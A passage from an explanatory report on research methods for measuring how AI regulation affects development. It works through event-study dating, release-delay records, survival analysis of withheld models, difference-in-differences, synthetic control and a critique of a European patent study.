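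| Anticipation | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Failed comparison | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |

A gradual effect appears as a slope starting at the treatment date. The average over the three years is −2.5, which understates the eventual effect, so a study should also report the yearly figures.

In the failed comparison, the regulated developers were already falling one point further behind each year, and the rule did not change that. Subtracting the average before the date (−1.5) from the average after it (−5) would still give a slowdown of 3.5 points. The mistake is visible in the plot because the line has the same slope on both sides of the date.

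A gap that appears before a rule applies could mean that developers anticipated the rule or that the comparison is flawed, but anticipation cannot start before developers have heard of the rule. If European developers of general-purpose models had begun to fall behind in 2021, the AI Act's rules for those models could not be the reason. A gap that opened in 2024 could have either cause. Job advertisements for compliance staff, or companies' statements about why they postponed a project, can help to decide between the two.

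A flat line before the date is reassuring only if the estimates are precise. Few companies develop frontier models, so the confidence intervals are often wide. If each interval extends 3 points in both directions, the steady decline in the last row would not be statistically significant in any year before the rule. Even a precise flat line cannot rule out that something else happened to one of the groups just as the rule began.

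### How a wrong date hides an effect

Suppose a rule applies from August 2025 and slows regulated developers by 4 points a year. They start adjusting a year early by moving researchers to compliance work and dropping projects they expect to be hard to get approved, so half of the effect appears in 2024–25. They had also been 1 point a year slower all along, for reasons unrelated to the rule.

| Year from August | Regulated gain | Unregulated gain | Gap | Coefficient with 2024–25 as reference | Coefficient with 2023–24 as reference |
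|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 7 | 8 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| 2023–24 | 8 | 9 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| 2024–25 | 11 | 14 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| 2025–26 | 11 | 16 | −5 | −2 | −4 |

A researcher who uses the rule's official date and takes the year before it as the reference will estimate an effect of −2, half the true figure. If the confidence interval extends 3 points each way, it runs from −5 to +1, and the researcher will find no significant slowdown. With 2023–24 as the reference, the same data give an estimate of −4 and an interval from −7 to −1, so the slowdown is significant.

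The two coefficients of +2 are a warning sign. The regulated developers were unusually slow in the reference year, which makes them look unusually fast in the early years. A longer "before" period also reduces the error. Using the average gap over all three earlier years as the baseline gives an estimate of about −3.3, and leaving out 2024–25 gives the correct −4.

Choosing a date that is too early weakens the estimate in another way. If the gap had also been −1 in every earlier year, a study that counted the rule as starting in August 2021 would average three years of no effect with one of −2 and one of −4, giving an estimate of −1.2. Researchers should choose the main date in advance, based on what developers knew at the time, and report the results for other dates alongside it. Trying every date and keeping the one with the largest effect would often produce a "slowdown" even in random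 data.

Anticipation can also exaggerate a slowdown. The AI Act gave developers a reason to release models just before August 2025, since they got two more years to bring those models into compliance. Suppose a developer gains 12 points a year and the rule has no effect on its research, but it releases a model in July instead of September to qualify for the extra time. If that model adds 2 points, the developer gains 14 points in the year before the rule and 10 in the year after. Comparing the two years would then show a slowdown of 4 points a year, even though the developer's research didn't slow. On the plot, the coefficients rise just before the date, dip just after it, and return to zero in the second year.

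### How long each outcome takes to respond

Some of a rule's effects appear long after its official date. If the rule leads an investor to avoid the regulated country today, that country may lose a data centre that would have trained its first model in three or four years.

The observation period a study needs is the lag before the first visible effect plus the time it takes to collect enough data. There is little direct evidence on these lags for AI laws, so the figures below are mostly assumptions for planning a study. They allow:

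- one month for a release, as in the American framework, which gives the government up to 30 days with a model
- three months for hiring plans to change
- six months for an investment decision
- 30 months to build a data centre, although xAI fitted out its first large one, in an existing factory in Memphis, in about four months
- 12 months to plan, train, test and release a model

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and took another seven months to release it, in March 2023. Developers have become faster since, so a 12-month lag is on the cautious side.

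Each outcome then needs about a year of data. Hiring and investment vary with the season, and a developer that releases a major model every four months provides only three observations a year.

| Outcome | Lag in months | Observation period in months | Enough data, counting from August 2025 | Enough data, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of finished models | 1 | 13 | September 2026 | September 2027 |
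| Hiring | 3 | 15 | November 2026 | November 2027 |
| Investment | 6 | 18 | February 2027 | February 2028 |
| Models trained in existing data centres | 12 | 24 | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| New data centres in operation | 36 | 48 | August 2029 | August 2030 |
| Models trained in those data centres | 48 | 60 | August 2030 | August 2031 |

The lags in the last two rows are sums. Investment and construction take 6 + 30 = 36 months, and the first model from the new data centre takes another 12.

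In December 2026, a researcher has just enough data to study how the EU's obligations affected releases and hiring, but not how they affected the capabilities of new models. It is too early to study the effect of enforcement on any of these outcomes. A study that finds no loss of capabilities by 2027 would provide little evidence about effects through investment, because the data centres that investors decided not to build would not have trained a model by then, even if built.

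Waiting also makes the EU's effect harder to isolate, because other laws take effect in the meantime. SB 53 began to apply only five months after the EU's obligations, and it binds many of the American developers that a study might use as the unregulated group. If SB 53 slows them too, the study will underestimate the EU's effect. Almost every observation period in the table includes at least eight months of SB 53, and the later ones also include the RAISE Act.

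Researchers can shorten the wait by tracking building permits, chip orders and applications for grid connections, which reflect investment decisions long before a data centre opens. These measures are less reliable, since companies cancel some projects and apply for more sites than they mean to use. But they could reveal a fall in planned computing power before SB 53 and the RAISE Act have had much time to affect the computing power in operation.

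## Comparing release dates across jurisdictions

Regulation affects release dates sooner than it affects other outcomes, and companies announce these dates publicly. A researcher can look up when a model reached users in the United States and in the EU, calculate the gap, and ask whether regulation explains it. This gap, called the access delay, measures how long users waited for a model that already existed.

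Pharmacologists and economists have used the same method on medicines for half a century. In 1962 the US Congress began requiring proof that new drugs work, not only that they are safe. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, later compared the dates on which new drugs reached American and British patients, and found that many had reached Britain first. Critics of the 1962 law took this "drug lag" as evidence that it did harm. But release dates alone don't show whether a delay was harmful, because a delay that kept a dangerous drug off the market looks the same as any other. For example, the sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, while an American reviewer held up its approval until it was known to cause severe birth defects.

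### Building a record of releases

What counts as a release can determine the result. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, recommends recording the dates when a developer announces each model, offers it as a hosted service, and publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), as well as the date when a given group of users can use it in practice.

The table shows how much the access delay depends on the product and channel. The figures for Claude 3 Opus are from GovAI, the figure for Google's Bard chatbot is from Techzine's *Why Meta will keep its multimodal AI models out of Europe*, and the rest are from TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

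| Release | Channel | Wait in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Developer interface (API) | None |
| Claude 3 Opus | Web app | 71 days |
| Google Bard | Web app | Two months |
| Google's AI Overviews | Search results | Nine months, and then only in eight member states |
| Meta's AI chatbots | WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | 18 months |
| Llama 4 | Downloadable weights | Still withheld in April 2025 |

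Some releases are products built on a model. Meta's chatbots took 18 months to reach the EU, but programmers there could already download the Llama text models behind them. A study that counts products will tend to find longer delays than one that counts models, so the researcher should choose which to count before looking at any dates. The best date for when a capability reached a country is the earliest one on which anybody there could lawfully use the model through any channel, while the web app's release date is best for when ordinary people got it.

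For models that anyone can download, the release date in a jurisdiction should be the day people there could first use the model lawfully. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gives no rights to companies based in the EU, so the day Meta put the files online was not a European release date, even though Europeans could obtain copies.

The researcher also needs a reference jurisdiction, usually the United States, because most leading developers are there. Google opened Bard to American and British users in March 2023, to most of the world in May and to the EU in July. Techzine's figure of a two-month delay counts from the May launch, but EU users got access almost four months after American users.

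A model's availability can also vary within the EU. Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, counts 46 data protection authorities in the European Economic Area that could each interpret the law differently. Italy's authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT and later moved to ban the Chinese model DeepSeek, while some others only opened investigations. The safest approach is to record a date for each country and state the rule for combining them, such as using the day on which half of the EU's population had access.

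The study should count a release as delayed only if the gap exceeds a minimum, perhaps seven days, because a model that reaches Paris a few hours after San Francisco is not meaningfully late. It should also report whether a minimum of one day or thirty changes the result. If a model has not been released in a jurisdiction, the researcher should record the date of the last check and whether the company has promised a release there, cancelled it or said nothing.

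### What the GovAI study found

The largest study of this kind for AI covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI's researchers compared availability in the EU and the UK with availability in the United States and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
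| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta alone | about 26% | about 15% |
| Wait for a model while it led the ECI | 71 days for the web app of Claude 3 Opus | None |

The 68 delays and non-releases that GovAI counts are probably pairs of a model and a market, so a model held back from both the EU and the UK counts twice. Of 375 models, 11% were held back from the EU, or about 41, and 7% from the UK, or about 26. These add up to 67, which matches the total apart from rounding. Dividing 68 by 375 would give 18%, which overstates the share of models affected. If every model held back from the UK was also held back from the EU, companies held back only about 41 models.

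The researchers tentatively name regulation as the main cause, though not always the only one, in 56 of the 68 cases (82%). They attribute nine others to something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready, which leaves three cases in neither group. The 375 releases in two markets make 750 chances for a delay, and by the researchers' assessment regulation was the main cause of a delay in about 7.5% of them.

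Data protection law accounts for most of the regulatory cases, especially the question of whether developers may train on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other law had delayed a release. However, Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the Act's duties for these models applied only in the last ten months of the data, without fines. The researchers warned that enforcement could still create barriers.

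Delays became rarer over time, and between January and May 2026 the four companies did not hold back any publicly released model from the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests this is because the companies have grown into commercial organisations with proper compliance departments, and regulators have clarified how data protection law applies. Chance may also have contributed. At the study's average pace of four releases a month, there would be about 20 releases in five months. If each still had an 11% chance of a delay in the EU, the probability of seeing no delays would be 0.89²⁰, or about 10%. With 40 releases it would be about 1%. The pace has probably risen, so the improvement is likely to be real, but it is weak evidence about the AI Act's effect in particular.

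A change in the mix of companies could also change the overall rate. If Meta made 75 of the 375 releases, it would account for about 20 of the 41 European cases, and the other three companies would have a rate of about 7%. If Meta's share of releases then grew from a fifth to a half, the overall rate would rise from 11% to about 17% without any change in the law. A study of changes over time should therefore compare each company with itself. It should also account for the fact that one legal decision at Meta can hold back a whole family of models, so 375 releases provide much less information than 375 independent decisions would.

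A delay matters less to users who have a comparable model. Commey dates an actor's access to a capability from when the actor can use an adequate substitute. By that standard, most of the delays in the GovAI data may have affected European users little, because they could use a rival's model that was as good or better. GovAI reports one exception, the Claude 3 Opus web app.

### Models that have not arrived

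Models that never reached a jurisdiction have no release date there, but leaving them out can make the comparison misleading. Suppose one country's rules lead developers to withhold half of their models and release the rest without delay, while another country gets every model a month late. If the researcher leaves out the withheld models, the average delay is zero in the first country and one month in the second, so the first appears more open. Japan's health officials have met this problem with medicines, and now distinguish drug lag from "drug loss", in which a medicine's maker never starts developing it for Japan.

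Leaving out missing models also shortens the estimated delay when some of them will still arrive. Suppose companies have held back eight models from the EU. Four have since arrived, after 2, 2, 4 and 8 months. The other four are still missing 3, 6, 12 and 18 months after their American release. The completed delays average 4 months, which is too low because the models with the longest waits are the most likely to be left out. Treating the unfinished waits as if they had just ended raises the average to 6.9 months, which is still too low.

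Statisticians developed survival analysis for medical studies that end while some patients are still alive. A model that has not arrived after 12 months is like such a patient: its wait is longer than 12 months, but nobody knows by how much. In the terms of the method, the observation is censored. The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses each model for as long as the researcher has followed it:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ)

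S(t) is the share of models still unavailable after t months. The product runs over every time up to t at which a model became available, dⱼ is the number that became available at that time, and nⱼ is the number still unavailable and under observation just before then.

| Months since US release | Models under observation | Arrivals | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 60% |
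| 8 | 3 | 1 | 40% |

After two months, six of the eight models (75%) have not arrived. One of those six has only three months of data, so it drops out of the calculation before month 4. One of the remaining five arrives at month 4, and the estimated share yet to arrive falls to 75% × 4/5 = 60%. Another model drops out at six months, leaving three. One of those arrives at month 8, and the share falls to 60% × 2/3 = 40%.

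The median wait is 8 months, when the share first falls below half. This is twice the average of the completed delays. The area under the curve gives the average time without the model during the first year: 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4 = 7.5 months. Neither figure depends on what happens after the data end.

Estimating the full average wait requires an assumption about when the remaining models will arrive. The simplest is that a waiting model has the same chance of arriving every month. Commey makes the same assumption about how soon attackers and defenders find substitutes for a withheld model. The eight models waited a combined 55 months, and four arrived, so the estimated average wait is 55/4, or almost 14 months. Most of that figure depends on assuming that the monthly chance is constant.

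The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that models with unfinished waits are no less likely to arrive than others that have waited as long. This assumption fails if a company has quietly given up on the European release, or if it has launched a successor and no longer has a reason to release the old model. If the two models with the longest waits are cancelled for good, they have no delay to average. The study should then report that a quarter of the models will never arrive and analyse the waits of the others separately.

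Leaving out models that have not yet arrived can also create a false trend. Suppose that every year half of the withheld models arrive after 2 months and half after 10. As of May 2026, the average completed delay is 6 months for models from 2024 but 2 months for models held back since January 2026, because the slower half of the recent models has not arrived yet. Comparing the two averages would wrongly suggest that delays had fallen by two thirds. GovAI's main percentages avoid this error because they count non-releases along with delays.

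### Assigning a cause

Release dates don't show why a model was late, so researchers look for a reason in company announcements, press reports and regulators' documents. In July 2024, for instance, Meta announced that it would not release its next Llama model in the EU. The model could handle images, audio and video. Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* quotes a spokesperson who blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Anyone coding this case from public sources would attribute Meta's decision to regulation.

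That may be right, but companies have reasons to blame regulators. Davies (2024) reports that some experts see withholding AI products as a possible way to pressure EU policymakers. This tactic is easiest to use when the company gives the model away, because withholding it loses little revenue. Apple, which is not in GovAI's data, cited the EU's Digital Markets Act when it postponed its Apple Intelligence features, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) considered the link between the delay and Apple's concerns unclear. A company may also do the reverse and blame a legal delay on product readiness, for example to avoid drawing a regulator's attention.

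We can check Meta's explanation against what rivals did under the same law. OpenAI and Google offered models that could interpret images in the EU in 2024, so data protection law did not rule such models out, and something about Meta must have mattered too. Meta wanted to train on its users' public posts, and according to Arnal, Ireland's regulator imposed 87% of all GDPR fines in the EU in 2023, most of them on Meta. Meta therefore had more reason to be cautious than a company without that record. This supports Meta's explanation, but it also means we can learn little from the delay about how the law affects other developers.

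Researchers can also check whether a company releases a withheld product once the obstacle is gone. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, gave its opinion on training with personal data in December 2024. Each authority still had to interpret the opinion for itself, so the legal uncertainty remained. Meta's decision to withhold Llama 4 from the EU four months later therefore does not show that the legal question had been an excuse.

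Because the evidence varies so much, a study should grade it. A regulator's order is strong evidence, a company's statement backed by a regulator's documents is fairly strong, a statement alone is weaker, and a guess based on timing is weakest. Reporting the share of regulatory cases at each grade lets readers apply their own standard. GovAI's broad conclusion would fail only if many attributions were wrong, since the regulatory share would not fall to half unless 22 of the 56 cases attributed to regulation had some other main cause. The 82% figure is much less secure, because ten mistakes would reduce it to 68%.

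Two people should also code the cases independently. Suppose each assigns 56 of the 68 cases to regulation and they agree on 60 cases, or 88%. Two people who choose regulation that often would agree on about 71% of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.88 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the coding is correct, because both coders may have relied on the same misleading press release.

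### Separating the law from its enforcement

The UK kept GDPR in nearly the same form after it left the EU, so comparing the two holds the text of the law roughly constant. In GovAI's data, delays are more common in the EU than in the UK (11% against 7%), and the gap is wider for Meta (26% against 15%). This suggests that the text alone does not cause the delays. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower clarification of how the rules apply to language models.

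Arnal makes the same argument using Meta as an example. GDPR lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not override. The British regulator quickly accepted this as a basis for training on public posts. In the EU, companies waited months for the Board's opinion and then for the national authorities. If Arnal is right, the EU could remove part of the delay by deciding faster, without changing the law.

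The drug lag offers some support for this view. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. Companies still had to prove that their drugs worked, but reviews became much faster, and within a decade most new drugs that reached both the United States and Europe came to the United States first.

The 7% includes delays with commercial causes, so it cannot all be attributed to the text of the law. The other 4 percentage points cannot all be attributed to enforcement either, because the EU has laws that the UK lacks. For example, OpenAI launched ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in the UK in autumn 2024 but not in the EU. Davies mentions GDPR as a possible reason, while CEPA, a Washington think tank, points to uncertainty about the AI Act's ban on recognising emotions in workplaces and schools. The British launch makes the text of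 GDPR an unlikely explanation by itself, but it does not show whether enforcement or the AI Act was responsible.

The markets also differ in ways that affect release dates. The EU has more than six times as many people as the UK, which gives companies a stronger reason to release there, but it also has 24 official languages to support. Some companies plan a single European launch, so an EU rule can delay the UK release too. The UK's 7% would then include some of the effect of EU regulation, and comparing the two would understate that effect.

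### When the developer's own government restricts a model

The United States works as the reference only when American releases go ahead without interference, which was not the case in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control order on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

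According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. European and American users had lost access for the same 19 days, so a study that subtracts American dates from European ones would show no delay. A study that recorded only the first release would also miss the interruption, because that release was simultaneous in both jurisdictions. A release record therefore needs an end date for each period of access, and the study should report the days of lost access in each jurisdiction as well as the difference between them.

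On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without an export licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By 30 June some American organisations had regained access, but Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it for international partners. A European partner waiting for access therefore faced a delay that European law did not cause.

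GovAI's data end in May, before the withdrawals, but its researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Because an export control is also a government rule, a study should put these cases in a separate category for restrictions by the developer's own government, rather than group them with computing shortages and missing translations.

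US restrictions can also hide the effect of a European rule when the European delay is measured from the US release. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request and postponed the public launch. Suppose an American review of a finished model takes 30 days, and the developer's lawyers need 45 days to clear it for the EU. If both start on the same day, the measured European delay is 15 days, although European law alone would have delayed the release by 45. If the American review also takes 45 days, the measured delay is zero. If the developer discloses when the model was finished, counting from that date in every jurisdiction solves the problem.

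### Access delay and the speed of development

Delayed access is itself an effect of regulation, and it matters more as progress speeds up. CEPA quotes Věra Jourová, then a European commissioner, who was willing to accept products arriving one, two or even six months later than elsewhere. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR currently estimates, a user six months behind has models with a time horizon less than a third as long as the best ones.

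But the gap between release dates does not measure how fast developers improve their models. At the recent rate of 16.4 ECI points a year, the 71-day delay for Claude 3 Opus equals a loss of about 3 points, but that figure is meaningless as an estimate of slower development because Anthropic had already finished the model. A delay could still slow the development of later models, for instance by keeping a European laboratory from using the new model in its own research, but release dates don't show whether this happens.

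Researchers studying drug regulation also needed different data for this question. In the 1970s the economist Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared how many new drugs American and British companies produced for each dollar of research spending. The number fell in both countries in the 1960s, but more in the United States, and they attributed part of the extra decline to the 1962 law. Wardell's dates could not have shown this, because a drug that nobody develops has no release dates to compare. An AI rule can likewise slow a developer without delaying any release.

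## Comparing regulated and unregulated jurisdictions over time

To find out whether a rule slows development, researchers usually track some measure of progress in a regulated jurisdiction and in unregulated ones, before and after the rule. They have done this for the AI Act using patents, although patents are a weak measure of frontier capabilities. The two standard methods are difference-in-differences and synthetic control.

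### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences subtracts the unregulated group's change from the regulated group's. Each group's change is the change it would have had anyway (T) plus the rule's effect on it (E). With r for the regulated group and u for the unregulated one,

DiD = Eᵣ + (Tᵣ − Tᵤ) − Eᵤ

The estimate equals Eᵣ, the effect on the regulated group, if trends are parallel (Tᵣ = Tᵤ) and the rule does not affect the unregulated group (Eᵤ = 0). In the earlier example, where a rule reduced progress by 5 points for regulated developers and 2 points for comparison developers, the formula gives −5 + 0 − (−2) = −3.

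*Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out that trends that were parallel before a rule can still diverge afterwards for another reason. Suppose European and American developers both gain 8 points a year until reasoning models arrive. The Americans, who have more computing power to run them, then gain 15 points a year and the Europeans 12. Difference-in-differences gives an estimated effect of −3 points a year even if no rule had any effect. With only one period before the rule and one after it, researchers cannot check whether the earlier trends were parallel.

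Comparing only two countries is especially risky. *AI in Business*, a master's thesis by Ion (2025), compared France with the UK and found that business adoption of AI was 35 percentage points lower where an AI law existed. With one country in each group, that estimate includes the effect of anything else that changed adoption in France or Britain at the time. Most of the AI Act did not yet apply when the thesis appeared in June 2025, so an effect of that size is hard to believe. Ion also cautions that the law was too new to judge.

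### Synthetic control

A synthetic control replaces the simple average of the unregulated countries, called donors, with a weighted average that resembles the regulated country's past. In the simplest version, the researcher chooses the weights wⱼ that minimise

Σₜ (Yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ)²

over the years before the rule. Yₜ is the regulated country's outcome in year t and Yⱼₜ is donor j's. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. The researcher then keeps the weights fixed, and the estimated effect in each later year is Yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ.

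In this invented example, the rule starts in year 4:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated country | 10 | 13 | 16 | 17 |
| Donor A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Donor B | 16 | 22 | 28 | 34 |
| Simple average of donors | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Synthetic control (75% A, 25% B) | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |

The synthetic control matches the regulated country exactly for three years and then reaches 19 in year 4, so the estimated effect is 17 − 19 = −2. Difference-in-differences with the simple average of the donors, from year 3 to year 4, gives (17 − 16) − (24 − 20) = −3. This overstates the loss because the average donor was already growing by 4 a year and the regulated country by only 3.

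The method assumes that the weighted average would have continued to match the regulated unit without the rule. It also requires donors that are unaffected by the rule and have no large shocks of their own. A checklist in *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026) covers how close the match was before the rule, whether the researchers removed donors too unlike the regulated unit, and whether the result holds without the most heavily weighted donors.

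Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, a synthetic control can never be higher than the highest donor. If the regulated country was already ahead of all the others, no set of weights will match it.

### Testing for chance with few units

Studies of AI laws often have a single regulated unit, such as the EU, and ordinary standard errors are far too small when only one unit is treated. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a comparison between one treated unit and 100 untreated ones in which the treatment had no effect. A standard test at the 5% level should find a "significant" effect 5% of the time, but it found one 84% of the time. The regression fits the single treated unit perfectly, so the standard error leaves out that unit's random variation. With five treated units, the rate was still 15%.

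Researchers usually use placebo tests. They pretend that each unregulated country adopted the rule, build a synthetic control for it, and record the gap between the two. If the regulated country's gap is no larger than the gaps for the unregulated countries, chance could explain it. The p-value is the regulated country's rank by gap size, largest first, divided by the number of countries, including itself. If its gap is the third largest of 12, the p-value is 3/12, or 0.25.

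The smallest possible p-value is 1/N, where N is the number of units. In a well-known study of California's 1988 tobacco tax, California ranked first among 39 states, so the p-value was 1/39, or 0.026. With 12 units the minimum is 1/12, or about 0.083, so even an enormous effect could not be significant at the 5% level. Reaching that level with a single regulated unit requires about 20 unregulated ones.

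*Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (Lei and Sudijono, 2024) proposes leaving out two units at a time, which produces many more comparisons. The method can give p-values below 1/N, and it rarely produced false positives in the paper's simulations. With 12 units and a 5% test, however, the theory only guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 1/12, the same figure as before.

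The size of the economies also matters, because random changes partly cancel out in a large one, while one company's filings can noticeably move a small one's patent figures. Alvarez and colleagues note that standard tests based on the untreated units find too few effects when the treated unit is relatively large. Comparing the EU with the fluctuations of Norway or Israel could therefore miss a real effect.

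### The LSE study of European patents

In a paper published by the London School of Economics in July 2026, Tomić and Dragičević applied both methods to GDPR, the European Green Deal and the AI Act. They used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office, of which about 102,000 concern core AI techniques such as neural networks and machine learning. The table shows how much average yearly patenting grew from the period before each package to the period after it.

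| Package | Type of patent | Periods compared | EU | US | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Privacy technology | 2015–17 and 2019–22 | +22.6% | +47.4% | +40.4% |
| Green Deal | Green technology | 2016–18 and 2019–21 | +20.2% | +3.2% | +24.7% |
| AI Act | Core AI | 2016–20 and 2021 | +97.9% | +78.6% | +102.3% |

The paper emphasises that core AI patent filings grew by 19.3 percentage points more in the EU than in the United States. The EU therefore filed about 11% more of these patents in 2021 than if its filings had grown at the American rate (1.979/1.786 = 1.108). But it filed about 2% fewer than if they had grown at the rate of the rest of the world, so the sign of the estimate depends on the comparison group.

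The EU's lead over the United States may also have nothing to do with 2021. If European AI patents had grown by a steady 28% a year from 2016 to 2021 and American ones by a steady 23%, the table would show almost exactly the same two figures. European patents would have been growing faster all along, which violates the parallel trends assumption.

The paper tested for this by moving the AI Act's date three years earlier, and it found signs of an effect before the real date. It interprets this as anticipation, because the EU published an AI strategy in 2018, ethics guidelines in 2019 and a white paper in 2020. In a further regression, a running count of 17 EU policy documents on AI predicted European AI patents much better than the Act's own date did. Anticipation is possible, but a running count can only rise, and AI patents were rising almost everywhere. A useful placebo test would check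 whether the same count also predicts American patents.

The synthetic control had 11 donors: the United States, Japan, South Korea, China, Switzerland, Israel, Canada, Australia, the UK, Norway and Taiwan. For core AI, the synthetic EU was a weighted average of the United States (50%), the UK (22%), South Korea (19%) and Switzerland (10%), with weights rounded. After the AI Act was proposed, the EU's share of core-AI patents was 3.8 percentage points higher than the synthetic EU's.

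This estimate ranked 7th of 12 (p = 0.583), so it was not unusual. The ranks seem to run from the most negative estimate to the most positive, so six countries without the Act had lower estimates than the EU and five had higher ones.

The match before 2021 was also loose. The typical error was 0.050, which the authors consider adequate. If that figure is a fraction, as it would be for a share, the synthetic EU was typically off by 5 points before the Act, more than the 3.8-point effect. The Green Deal result supports reading the error as a fraction. There, the error before the package was 0.122, or 12.2 points on this reading, close to the estimated effect of 12.4 points. The authors attribute that effect to a difference that already existed. The EU led every donor in green patents, so no weighted average of donors could match it.

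Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that a single year of data after the AI Act's proposal prevents strong claims, and they treat the synthetic control as one piece of evidence among several. They conclude that the three packages did not suppress innovation, but these tests are too weak to support that. For GDPR, the estimate was −4.6 points with a p-value of 0.25. A loss of that size would matter, but the test could not distinguish it from chance.

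### Dates, comparison countries and subsidies

The date of the proposal is a defensible starting point for a study of AI patents in general, but 2021 is too early to show much. The Commission published its draft on 21 April, when almost a third of the year had passed, and many of that year's applications must have covered earlier research. No company had to comply with any part of the Act until years later. At most, the result measures how the prospect of a law affected patenting in the first eight months after the draft was published.

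The comparison countries are partly regulated too, since American and British developers fall under the Act when they offer their systems in the EU. The US and UK make up 72% of the synthetic EU. If the prospect of the Act also reduced patenting there, the study would underestimate the Act's effect. The authors report that AI patents grew by 51% in the UK and 87% in the EU, and argue that this is further evidence against the view that regulation stifles innovation. Comparing the UK with the EU has the same weakness, and Brexit may also have affected British research.

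Subsidies are an even bigger problem. The EU paired the AI Act with the €43 billion Chips Act and about €15 billion for digital, industrial and space research. Suppose the money raised the EU's patent share by 8 points and the AI Act lowered it by 4. The study would find a gain of 4 points, and anyone who attributed that gain to the AI Act would wrongly conclude that the Act had raised the EU's share.

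The authors tried to separate the effects of regulation and industrial policy by including both in their regressions, but the two rose together so closely (the correlation was above 0.95) that the estimates became unstable. They therefore interpret the AI Act result as the effect of the whole policy package. They also tested 16 other possible confounders, including the pandemic and the growth of Chinese patenting, and report that none overturned their main findings. These checks can only address factors that researchers think to include and can measure.

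They consider GDPR the clearest test of regulation alone because no comparable subsidies came with it. The EU also had its worst result in this case, with its privacy patents growing 24.8 percentage points less than American ones.

They reply that this gap reverses among higher-quality patents, where the EU gained 70.9% and the United States 44.2%. They count a patent as high quality if its applicants come from more than one country or it has at least three inventors. This filter could favour Europe. A patent shared by a French and a German company would qualify on its applicants alone, but one shared by a Californian and a Texan company would not, so growing cooperation within Europe could look like rising quality. Their own checks also raised doubts about whether the parallel trends assumption holds for GDPR.

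### Where the inventors live

Patent records list the addresses of both the inventor and the applicant, usually a company. Tomić and Dragičević used these records to test the claim that Europe loses its AI researchers to the United States. In 2022, inventors living in the US contributed the equivalent of 98.3 AI patents to EU applicants, while inventors living in the EU contributed 76.6 to US applicants. Tomić and Dragičević report the difference, 21.7 patents, as a net flow to the EU, down from 47.4 in 2018.

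These figures measure who owns the inventions of people living elsewhere, not who moved. A French researcher who moves to San Francisco to join an American company counts as an American inventor with an American applicant and is counted in neither flow, even though this is the kind of move that people worried about a brain drain have in mind. If a German company opens a laboratory in California, the laboratory's patents count as a flow of talent to the EU, though the research takes place in the United States. To test for a brain drain, a study would have to follow the same people over time, for example through their employment histories.

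### The research-spending gap

The study's most quotable result is that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States. It comes from a decomposition, which divides a gap between two places among its possible causes. The share attributed to factor k is

shareₖ = βₖ × (difference in factor k) / (total gap)

where βₖ is how much research spending changes, on average, when factor k rises by one unit. Suppose each extra unit of venture capital goes with 0.1 percentage points more research spending, the US has three more units than the EU, and the total gap is 1 point. Venture capital then accounts for 30% of the gap.

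The paper estimated these relationships from 33 countries between 2005 and 2023, using total research spending as a percentage of GDP. Fragmented capital markets accounted for 51% of the gap, the mix of industries for 48%, public research spending for 34%, venture capital for 12% and market integration for 8%. Regulation accounted for 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0% to 9.7%, and was not statistically significant in any of four alternative versions of the analysis. The shares add up to about 155%, which the paper attributes to covariances between the factors, so they can't be read as separate portions of the gap. Public research spending is also part of the total research spending it is supposed to explain.

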